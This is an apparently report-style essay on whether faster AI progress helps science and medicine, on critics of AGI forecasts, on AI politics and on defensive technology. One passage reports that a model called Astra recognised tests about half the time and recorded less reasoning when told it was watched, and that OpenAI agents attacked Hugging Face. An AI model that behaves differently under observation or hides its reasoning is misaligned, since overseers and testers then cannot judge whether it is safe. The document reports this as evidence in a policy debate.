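Codreanu and colleagues surveyed 637 American and British scientists for *AI in Science* (September 2026), a study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech. The scientists said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25% said it had shrunk. Codreanu and colleagues conclude that when AI speeds up the early stages of research, later stages such as testing and checking become the bottleneck.

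Science can keep speeding up even as its backlog of untested ideas grows. If a laboratory used to have 10 ideas a year and test 8, and now has 40 and tests 12, it tests 50% more ideas even though its backlog grows by 28 a year instead of 2. It may also have better ideas to choose from, but the extra ideas help patients only if the laboratory can pick out the good ones.

Anna Pertl, a doctoral student in Massachusetts, asked Co-Scientist how to attack MYC, a protein that goes out of control in most cancers. It misunderstood the question, and she and a colleague spent almost an hour correcting it, according to Infobae's *La IA ya propone las ideas de los científicos* (2026). Overnight, it produced 108 strategies and rejected all but one, an idea her laboratory had never considered. When she later asked for strategies that would fit the time and budget of a doctorate, it found none.

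Economists and computer scientists disagree about how much this matters. Noahpinion's *A golden age of science is coming* argues that science has been short of talented researchers, and that AI removes the shortage because people can build more chips and run more AI agents on them. Even if agents can't solve any one problem much faster, they can work on many at once. AI Snake Oil's *Could AI slow science?* replies that the number of papers published each year grew 500-fold between 1900 and 2015, yet progress stayed constant or slowed by the measures it cites. It compares using AI to adding lanes to a motorway when the delay is at a toll booth.

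Clinical trials are the main bottleneck in medicine, so the argument for a golden age is weaker for drugs, which must be tested in patients, than for problems whose answers a computer can check. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) also treats validation of AI-generated ideas as the biggest question facing science funders.

### Could better drugs make trials shorter?

Amodei answers that trials are slow largely because most new drugs barely work. A trial comparing two groups needs roughly 16/*d*² people in each, where *d* is the size of the drug's effect divided by the normal variation between patients. Each group needs 400 people if *d* is 0.2, which is a small effect, but only 25 if *d* is 0.8. Amodei points out that regulators approved mRNA vaccines for Covid in nine months and thinks they could have done it in about two.

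Those trials also finished quickly because so many people were catching Covid. Researchers testing a drug against a slow disease have to wait longer to see who gets ill, however good the drug is. They also need about 3,000 people in a trial to have a 95% chance of seeing even one case of a side effect that affects one patient in 1,000. Doctors might accept the risk of missing such a side effect when treating someone dying of cancer, but they would be much less willing to accept it for a pill that healthy 40-year-olds will take for decades.

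Both problems are worst for drugs against ageing itself. No trial has yet shown that a drug slows ageing in people. The planned TAME trial of metformin, an old diabetes drug, would follow more than 3,000 people aged 65 to 79 for six years. Amodei notes that some drugs lengthen the maximum lifespan of rats by 25 to 50%, but rats live only a few years, so researchers can quickly see whether a drug lengthens their lives.

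He thinks the most important missing tool may be a reliable biomarker of ageing, such as a blood test that measures how fast someone is ageing. If it worked, a trial could last months instead of decades. But a drug might improve the test result without slowing ageing. To rule this out, researchers would have to show that people whose results improved lived longer, which would also take years. AI can search old medical records for a promising biomarker, but it can't use them to find out what a new drug will do.

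### How much longer would people live?

Amodei argues that doubling the lifespan would continue a trend, because life expectancy rose from about 40 to 75 during the twentieth century. He acknowledges that most of that gain came from preventing early deaths, often in childhood. A child saved from measles may live another 70 years, but an 80-year-old saved from cancer may die of heart disease a few years later.

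Curing even a major disease would add little to life expectancy. *In Search of Methuselah* (Olshansky, Carnes and Cassel, 1990) estimated that eliminating all cancer would add only about three years in the United States. The gain is small because adults' risk of dying doubles roughly every eight years. If cancer causes a quarter of deaths, curing it would lower the death rate at each age by a quarter, giving people the death rate of those about three years younger.

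The next table extends this calculation, assuming that a 30-year-old has a 0.07% chance of dying within a year and that this risk doubles with every eight years of age.

| What changes from age 30 | Average age at death |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 79 |
| Death rates fall by 25% at every age | 83 |
| Death rates fall by 50% | 87 |
| Death rates fall by 90% | 106 |
| People age half as fast, so the risk doubles every 16 years | 114 |

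Halving the speed of ageing would lengthen lives more than preventing nine out of ten deaths at every age, because it would delay all the diseases of old age together. It would still leave people well short of 150. Someone already 70 when a drug that did this arrived would gain far fewer years than a 30-year-old.

In *Implausibility of radical life extension in humans in the twenty-first century*, Olshansky, Willcox and colleagues (2024) found that gains in life expectancy had slowed since 1990 in some of the world's longest-lived populations. They concluded that radical life extension is implausible this century unless medicine can markedly slow ageing. Amodei could accept this conclusion, since he expects AI to achieve that. The data predate powerful AI, so they are good evidence about ordinary medical progress but only weak evidence about what much faster progress could do.

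Curing diseases also has benefits that these averages don't measure. Someone who avoids Alzheimer's disease may live only slightly longer but in much better health.

### How much depends on the frontier?

Many people die because they never receive treatments that doctors already have. Kruk, Gage and colleagues (2018), in *Mortality due to low-quality health systems in the universal health coverage era*, estimated that 8.6 million people a year in low- and middle-income countries die of conditions that good health care could have treated. About 5 million of these people had received poor care and 3.6 million had received none. Together they account for about one in seven deaths worldwide. Existing AI could help with diagnosis in clinics without specialists, but patients would still need nurses, medicines and the money to pay for them. So *m*, the share of the benefit that depends on faster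 frontier progress, is close to zero for these deaths.

For undiscovered treatments, *m* depends on what is delaying them. Suppose only a much more capable AI can discover a drug that slows ageing, and that testing and approval then take eight years. If the AI arrives in 2030, patients get the drug in 2038, and if it arrives in 2029, they get it in 2037. A year of acceleration still brings the benefit forward by a full year despite the trials, so *m* is close to one.

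A shortage of trials has a different effect. If hospitals can test only 100 new drugs a year and 500 are already waiting, a drug discovered a year earlier may spend an extra year in the queue. Then *m* is close to zero unless the new drug is so much better than the others that it can go straight to the front. More trial capacity and faster reviews would help whether or not the next model came sooner. US health regulators announced measures to speed up drug trials in autumn 2026.

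Faster frontier progress could therefore matter most for ageing, because nobody knows how to slow it in people and even perfect access to today's medicine would leave most people dying before 100. The benefits there are also the least certain and would take the longest to confirm. For cancer and heart disease, companies already have many candidates to test, so trials cause a larger share of the delay and *m* is probably lower.

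## Do present political choices matter more than forecasts of distant capabilities?

The benefits that depend most on faster frontier progress, such as a drug that slows ageing, are the hardest to confirm in advance. Some critics think governments should stop basing policy on such promises. They argue that the future depends more on what people decide now about using, owning and regulating AI than on what later systems might be able to do. But they disagree with each other about how powerful AI will become and whether the speed of its development matters.

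### Fast progress, slow effects

Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor set out the normal technology view in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world gradually. A new capability affects society only after developers have turned it into a product, users have learned what it is good for, and organisations and laws have adapted. A better model doesn't necessarily shorten any of these steps. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they give the example of air traffic control, which still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology despite the enormous cost of not replacing it. They also note that almost a year after ChatGPT first offered "thinking" models, fewer than 1% of its users used one on any given day.

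Some of these limits slow the development of AI as well as its use. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a published debate with Narayanan, the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra discusses agents that book travel. Developers have to let such an agent fail at real bookings before they can correct it, and few customers want it to fail on theirs.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's effects to be slow even if capabilities advance rapidly, so they say that a disappointing model or a breakthrough shouldn't change whether people accept their view. They conclude that people can worry less about the speed of development and should concentrate on how they deploy AI. Narayanan said in Mounk's interview, *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary*, that the transformation would take decades and that people have "a lot of collective agency" in shaping it.

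In late 2026 there was a clear gap between what AI could do and how it was used. A columnist in Mint's *Data-centre slowdown* points out that OpenAI had released 722 manuscripts with solutions to 377 open questions in mathematics, while the columnist's own bank still had no chatbot that could reliably sort out a problem with a transfer. AI's small effect on American productivity so far also fits the normal technology view, but it is equally consistent with large effects being about to begin.

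Cal Newport, a computer scientist who writes about technology and work, goes much further. In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* (2026), he says that nobody knows how to build superintelligence and that it may not be possible. He dismisses recursive self-improvement as a trope that futurists have promoted since the 1960s, but an idea's age isn't evidence against it. People talked about flying machines for centuries before anyone built one. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about the economy is safer because it would hold even if capabilities kept improving quickly.

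They concede that "AI as Technology" would have been a better title, because readers take "normal" to mean unimportant. Some critics of the industry dislike the word for other reasons. Watters (2026) rejects it in *Refusing "Normal Technology"*, a talk to educators.

### Who gains from promises of AGI?

The AI Now Institute, which studies the power of technology companies, objects to the use of AGI in public debate as "the argument to end all other arguments". When people complain about a data centre's emissions, they hear that AGI will solve climate change, as Eric Schmidt suggested. When they defend public funding for science, someone can answer that AGI will soon make it unnecessary. People who promised earlier technical fixes had to explain how the technology would solve the problem, but those who promise AGI can skip the explanation because the system doesn't exist yet.

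AI Now also offers a precedent for the race argument. In the 1980s the Reagan administration feared that Japan would dominate AI and spent a billion dollars on the Strategic Computing Initiative, which fell short of its own goals. Like today's developers, its planners relied on more computing power and data. The episode is a good warning that fear of a rival can make a government waste money, but it is weak evidence that today's methods will fail, because they have already achieved far more.

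James O'Sullivan, a lecturer in digital humanities at University College Cork, used the phrase "manufacture of inevitability" in *The Politics Of Superintelligence* (December 2025) to describe how a forecast can help bring about what it predicts. Executives say AGI is coming whatever anyone does. Investors then fund it because it seems near, researchers go where the money is, and governments hold back regulation to protect their own companies. Other kinds of AI lose money and talent, so the prediction looks more credible each year. O'Sullivan adds that forecasters have long placed human-level AI about 5 to 20 years away, which is close enough to justify investment but far enough away to put off accountability.

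AI development is already harming some people, and measuring that harm requires no theory of superintelligence. O'Sullivan cites Boxtown, a mostly Black, working-class neighbourhood of Memphis, where Elon Musk's AI company emits an estimated 1,200 to 2,000 tons of nitrogen oxides and other pollutants.

O'Sullivan and AI Now also distrust people who warn about extinction, because they think such warnings make AI look all-powerful and its builders look indispensable. This may explain why an executive would enjoy giving a warning, but it doesn't explain as well why some executives have asked for outside inspectors and slower progress. It also doesn't settle whether the warnings are true.

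Angela Müller and Matthias Spielkamp of AlgorithmWatch, a European organisation that investigates automated decisions, take long-term risks more seriously. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, they complain that officials treat AGI as a fixed fact rather than a possible outcome that societies could promote or avoid. They also object to false precision, because a survey of experts collects personal judgements about something unprecedented, unlike a record of repeated coin tosses. Multiplying such a guess by trillions of future lives gives a result that outweighs every present concern, including human rights. They think these calculations also neglect dangers with more complicated causes. For example, rights violations could erode a democracy until it can no longer cooperate with others against a real catastrophe.

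This criticism applies to models like those of Bostrom and Jones, whose results depend on inputs that nobody can measure. But a government that lets a company train a more powerful system accepts the risk whether or not anyone has estimated it.

In *Power and Progress* (2023), the economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson argue from history that people choose the direction of technology, and that most workers share in the gains only when they have enough power to claim them. The cotton gin made the American South much more productive and helped slavery spread. During the early Industrial Revolution, British output grew for decades while wages barely rose. Workers did better after new industries created new kinds of jobs, and after trade unions and wider voting rights gave them more influence. Acemoglu and Johnson want governments to encourage AI that helps people do more, for example by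 changing taxes that favour machines over employees.

Their history weakens the argument that faster growth automatically makes most people better off. It offers much weaker support for slowing down, because employers can use a new technology to replace workers whether it arrives quickly or slowly.

### Putting the argument together

These critics start from different places, but their reasoning has a common core:

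1. The benefits and harms of AI depend mainly on how people use it and who controls it.
2. Forecasts of distant capabilities are too unreliable to justify large costs now.
3. Political choices made now can change how AI develops and who gains from it.
4. Talk of inevitable AGI discourages the public from making those choices and leaves them to a few companies.
5. So governments should base AI policy on present effects and the public's priorities, and shouldn't speed up development for the sake of promised capabilities.

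The second premise also undermines some arguments for slowing down, because if forecasts are too weak to justify speed, they are also too weak to justify a pause meant only to prevent a distant catastrophe. Narayanan and Kapoor accept this and oppose most restrictions on developers. The counterargument can therefore remove much of the case for acceleration without justifying pacing.

The first premise is strong when applied to economic benefits but weaker when applied to some dangers. The journalist Derek Thompson made this point in May 2026 in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*. He agreed that AI's effects on jobs have been slow, but considered its risks abnormal because models develop abilities that surprise even their makers. Narayanan and Kapoor replied in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They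 conceded that a hacker can use AI to do harm without waiting for an organisation to adopt it, and based their case on society's ability to defend itself.

AI companies can use a new model in their own research the day they finish training it, so they don't have to wait for anyone else to adopt AI. Narayanan and Kapoor don't expect recursive self-improvement to produce superintelligence, because a system can't remove obstacles in the outside world by improving its own design. But they admit in a footnote that their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI learns to improve itself. Their August 2026 essay, listed in *At a glance*, reported early evidence from two case studies that AI agents couldn't yet do open-ended AI research, but Amodei credits recursive self-improvement with most of that summer's speed-up. Both could be right if AI was doing more of the routine work while people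 still decided what to study.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue less convincingly that keeping AI under control without aligning it "doesn't even seem particularly hard". They wrote that in 2025, before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. Rodriguez (2026) reports in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* that, about half the time, OpenAI's Astra model detected that researchers were testing it. It also wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading. OpenAI released Astra even though the testers said they couldn't tell whether it was safe.

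That release is a good example of what the critics mean by leaving decisions to companies. But anyone who wants the public to decide such cases also needs some idea of what the next model might be able to do.

### What has politics changed so far?

On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, and customers got them back on 1 July. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. A June executive order had asked companies to give officials access to top models up to 30 days before release, under a "voluntary framework", and said it did not require licensing. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) argues that the United States now has a licensing system in practice.

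These events are evidence that AI companies can be stopped, but they affected who could use the models, and when, much more than the speed of research. Customers lost access for 19 days, during which Anthropic could keep training the next model. A 30-day wait before each release would similarly delay public access without necessarily delaying the company's work.

Weeks earlier, Narayanan and Kapoor had written that a government intervention is extraordinary if it restricts people because of harm that hasn't happened yet, burdens people who aren't directly responsible for the harm, or bypasses the normal democratic process. They think an intervention with more of these features needs a stronger justification. The June withdrawal has at least the last two, since it restricted a toolmaker and relied on executive power without a new law.

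They also warn that such powers tend to grow. Other developers can match frontier models within months, so a government that wants to stop dangerous abilities from spreading would next have to restrict freely downloadable models, and then perhaps published research. They point out that the US once restricted exports of encryption software and opened a criminal investigation into a programmer who had released some. It later lifted most of these restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking.

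The licensing system's secrecy is a further problem, even for people who favour licensing. The Information reported that the administration was still refusing in early November to release information about the framework. This makes it hard for companies to plan, and voters can't judge whether officials are blocking dangerous models or punishing companies they dislike.

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic was about how people use models that already exist. Anthropic sought assurances that the government wouldn't use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions and designated the company a supply-chain risk, and an appeals court upheld the designation 2–1 in September 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*. Whoever wins, the result will affect what soldiers and police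 can do with AI far more than how soon a better model appears.

State laws have also mostly influenced how companies behave. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, but doesn't limit how fast they can train. Supporters of faster development have still fought hard to stop states from regulating AI. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to drop a proposed ban on state rules, and that December Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge such rules in court. Opponents of state rules may fear that reporting requirements will lead to stricter laws, or that companies will have to follow 50 different sets of rules.

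Opposition to data centres could affect speed more directly, because training needs computing power. Data Center Watch, a project that tracks local campaigns, found that by March 2025 opponents had blocked $18 billion worth of American projects and delayed another $46 billion. Data centres have since become an issue in the 2026 midterm elections. Many opponents object to higher electricity bills, scarce water or dirty air rather than to better AI. If a company responds by building in the next county, their opposition changes where the data centre is and who lives with its effects, but doesn't slow AI.

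Even a substantial loss of computing power would shorten the United States' lead over China only slightly. The Institute for Progress's estimates imply that each halving of the American advantage in computing power shortens the lead by about 3.25 months, before counting distillation. If local opposition cut American developers' computing power by a tenth (an invented figure), the lead would shrink by 3.25 × log₂(1/0.9), or about half a month. Bessent's warning that nothing else would matter if China pulled ahead would lead one to expect a much larger loss.

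American chip controls have left Chinese developers short of computing power, the clearest case of politics changing the speed of frontier AI. Governments can therefore slow AI down when they want to, though so far the US government has wanted to do this only to China.

Two-thirds of Americans, across the political spectrum, think AI is moving too fast, according to Rodriguez. Some politicians agree, including Representative Yassamin Ansari, who called in November 2026 for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence, as reported in Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow as Meta Chief Warns*. But voters who share this concern can still care more about rent or health care on election day. Some may also think that slowing down means losing ChatGPT, though Rodriguez points out that people could keep using today's models even if companies stopped building stronger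 ones.

### How good have the forecasts been?

The critics' second premise is that forecasts of AI are unreliable. Recent forecasts were wrong mostly because they expected too little progress. Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of predictions in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026). Superforecasters (people with excellent records of prediction) and the general public were the least accurate. AI experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred. Company leaders, whom critics often accuse of hype, were only slightly too optimistic.

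Todd was more optimistic than most but also expected too little. Todd predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026, but models reached 94% by September. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026. By Todd's count, it had reached $100 billion by July.

Some arguments against AGI have also become less convincing. AI Now cited scholars who argue that AI can only reflect and remix what people have already created, which is much harder to believe now that AI has solved problems that mathematicians had been unable to solve. AI Now also cited a 2025 survey of nearly 500 AI researchers, in which 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce AGI, and they may still be right.

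If forecasters keep erring in the same direction, it is better to correct for the error than to ignore their forecasts. Todd's results suggest preparing for faster progress than most outsiders expect, though they don't justify preparing for even faster progress than company leaders predict.

Predictions about society have a worse record than technical ones. In 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, described what AI might look like in 2026. Narayanan and Kapoor call his technical predictions "eerily accurate" but say that his social predictions were mostly wrong about the direction of change, and that he has conceded this. They add that many people expected AI to manipulate elections, while few expected chatbots to become companions or to encourage some users' delusions. This supports their main point, because officials who know what a model will be able to do still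 don't know how people will use it.

Narayanan and Kapoor have themselves predicted that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. Scott Alexander, another co-author of *AI 2027*, objected that evolution never selected people for skill at forecasting, so there is no reason to think humans are near the limit. Narayanan and Kapoor answered that human ability comes more from tools than from biology, and that better AI will help human forecasters too.

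The forecasting prediction still holds, but barely. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Ben Wilson) reports that on questions from May to August 2026, a team of ten professional forecasters finished 0.26 points per question ahead of the ten best bots, a statistical tie. In spring 2025 the gap had been 20 points. On persuasion, *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg and colleagues, June 2026) found AI nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. Giving to charity costs money, but donors don't necessarily think it is against their interests, so the study isn't a decisive test.

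*AI is not normal technology* (2026), a reply posted on the forum LessWrong, suggests that the normal technology view is popular mainly because people would like it to be true. Wishful thinking is a good reason to check a belief carefully, but people who hope AI will cure ageing before they die may be thinking wishfully too.

### Deciding before AGI arrives

In *AGI and Democracy*, Seth Lazar and Alex Pascal argue that the possibility of AGI is a reason for political action now. They note that the leading developers are openly trying to build it and expect to succeed within two to five years. Even some prominent sceptics don't rule it out this decade. If the public waits for certainty, it may lose the chance to influence the outcome, so Lazar and Pascal want democracies to ask whether they should allow the pursuit of AGI at all.

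Their argument depends on only a modest forecast. Suppose AGI has a 20% chance of arriving within five years, and a competent regulator takes four years to create (these figures are invented). A government that waits until AGI is certain will have no regulator when it needs one. If a government starts now and AGI never comes, it will have spent some money on an agency that can supervise ordinary AI.

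This also shows why present choices and forecasts aren't really alternatives. OpenAI's *The Silent Consensus*, whose author writes in a personal capacity, warns that people could make wise decisions at every step and still reach a future they don't want. The essay imagines companies whose AI does research, negotiates contracts and allocates capital better than people can. Each owner has a good commercial reason to stop interfering, because interference only slows the business. If owners everywhere do this, people may lose control of the economy although nobody chose that. A government that looked only at present effects could approve every step toward that outcome.

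People can also think about AI's long-term future, and expect enormous capabilities, without believing that superintelligence is inevitable. Alexandr Wang, now Meta's chief AI officer, warned in November 2026 that "superintelligence is arriving" and that people might lose control of it. In the same post, according to Common Dreams, Wang urged the industry to ask whether superintelligence has to come at all, not just how to make it safe.

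The harder problem is how the public should choose. Elections settle many issues at once, and few voters have time to study training runs. California has created the first state-run programme for public deliberation in the United States, and a new law is meant to make it permanent. Such a programme could let residents question experts and discuss what risks they would accept. It couldn't bind companies in other states or in China, so applying the results there would still require national laws and international agreements.

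### Choosing a direction as well as a speed

Governments can also speed up some technologies and slow others. In a 2002 paper on existential risks, Nick Bostrom proposed advancing protective or beneficial technologies ahead of dangerous ones, which he called differential technological development. The order matters because a vaccine helps most if it exists before the outbreak.

Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, developed a version called defensive acceleration, or d/acc, in *My techno-optimism* (2023). Buterin shares Andreessen's enthusiasm for technology but wants to favour tools that make defence easier than attack. Examples include air filters that stop diseases from spreading indoors, and software that can be proved free of certain flaws. The "d" also stands for decentralisation and democracy, because a defence that puts everyone under one government's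 control creates a new danger.

Narayanan and Kapoor's proposals for resilience would fit easily into this programme. They want laboratories that sell synthetic DNA to screen orders for dangerous sequences. They also want schools, hospitals and power grids to get help finding their security flaws, including rewards for experts who report them. These measures would be useful even against attackers who didn't use AI. Narayanan and Kapoor blame slow progress on politics, since resilience needs money from legislators and cooperation between many agencies, while a president can restrict a company with a single order.

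A simple calculation shows how defence and speed interact. Suppose a new model can find serious flaws in hospital software. Let *d* be the number of months that hospitals need to fix the flaws once they can use the model, *g* the number of months after its release before attackers have an equally capable model, and *e* the number of months of early access that hospitals get before release. Then hospitals are exposed for

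**d − g − e months**

The figures in the table are invented.

| Case | d | g | e | Months of exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 12 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Hospitals get early access | 12 | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| Hospitals make repairs faster | 8 | 6 | 0 | 2 |
| Early access and faster repairs | 8 | 6 | 3 | None |
| AI progress doubles in speed, repairs don't | 12 | 3 | 0 | 9 |
| AI progress and repairs both double in speed | 6 | 3 | 0 | 3 |

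Whether faster AI helps or harms the hospitals depends on whether they can keep up with it. Narayanan and Kapoor's own account suggests they can't, because organisations adapt slowly however capable the technology is. AI may take years to make a hospital more productive, while a criminal could use it against the hospital within days. So even people who hold the normal technology view have a reason to care about the speed of development.

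Public money can also steer AI towards medicine and clean energy. Commercial developers build what customers will pay for, so they leave out many useful things that nobody can sell at a profit. A government could fund more clinical trials, a reliable biomarker of ageing or better access to electricity data, all of which would make existing AI more useful. Public funding would also partly answer O'Sullivan's complaint that the pursuit of AGI draws resources away from other kinds of research.

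The main objection is that general models are hard to steer toward some uses and away from others. A model that finds security flaws for a hospital can also find them for a thief, and one that designs better vaccines may also help design a more dangerous virus. The coding skill that makes an agent useful to a small business also speeds up AI research. Developers can train a model to refuse harmful requests, but an attacker can split a harmful task into harmless-looking pieces. Narayanan and Kapoor compared building a model that nobody can misuse to building a computer that nobody can use for bad things.

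This objection is much stronger against trying to steer a model's abilities than against controlling access to the model and to the materials needed to misuse it. Nobody can separate beneficial from dangerous biological knowledge inside a general model, but a DNA supplier can refuse an order, and a government can choose who gets a new model first. Neither measure would help much against a system that escaped its developers' control before release. Buterin has acknowledged that defence might not be enough if superintelligence comes soon. In *d/acc: one year later* (2025), he suggested stricter liability and, if that failed, giving the world a way to cut its available computing power by 90 to 99% for a year or two.

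In October 2026, more than two dozen researchers proposed a pause of perhaps ten years in which factories would stop making chips that can train frontier models and make "inference-only" chips instead. William Fithian and Wesley Holliday, two of the group, explain in *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse* (Nautilus) that such chips would run existing models efficiently but be impractical for training new ones. Hospitals and businesses could keep adopting today's AI while frontier development stopped.

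Running a model is harder to separate from training one than this suggests. Much of reinforcement learning consists of running a model, and inference-only chips could do that part while a smaller stock of older chips did the rest. Holliday says manufacturers could set the new chips to run only approved models, which would partly prevent this but give whoever approves the models enormous power. A ten-year pause would also delay any treatment that only a better model could discover.
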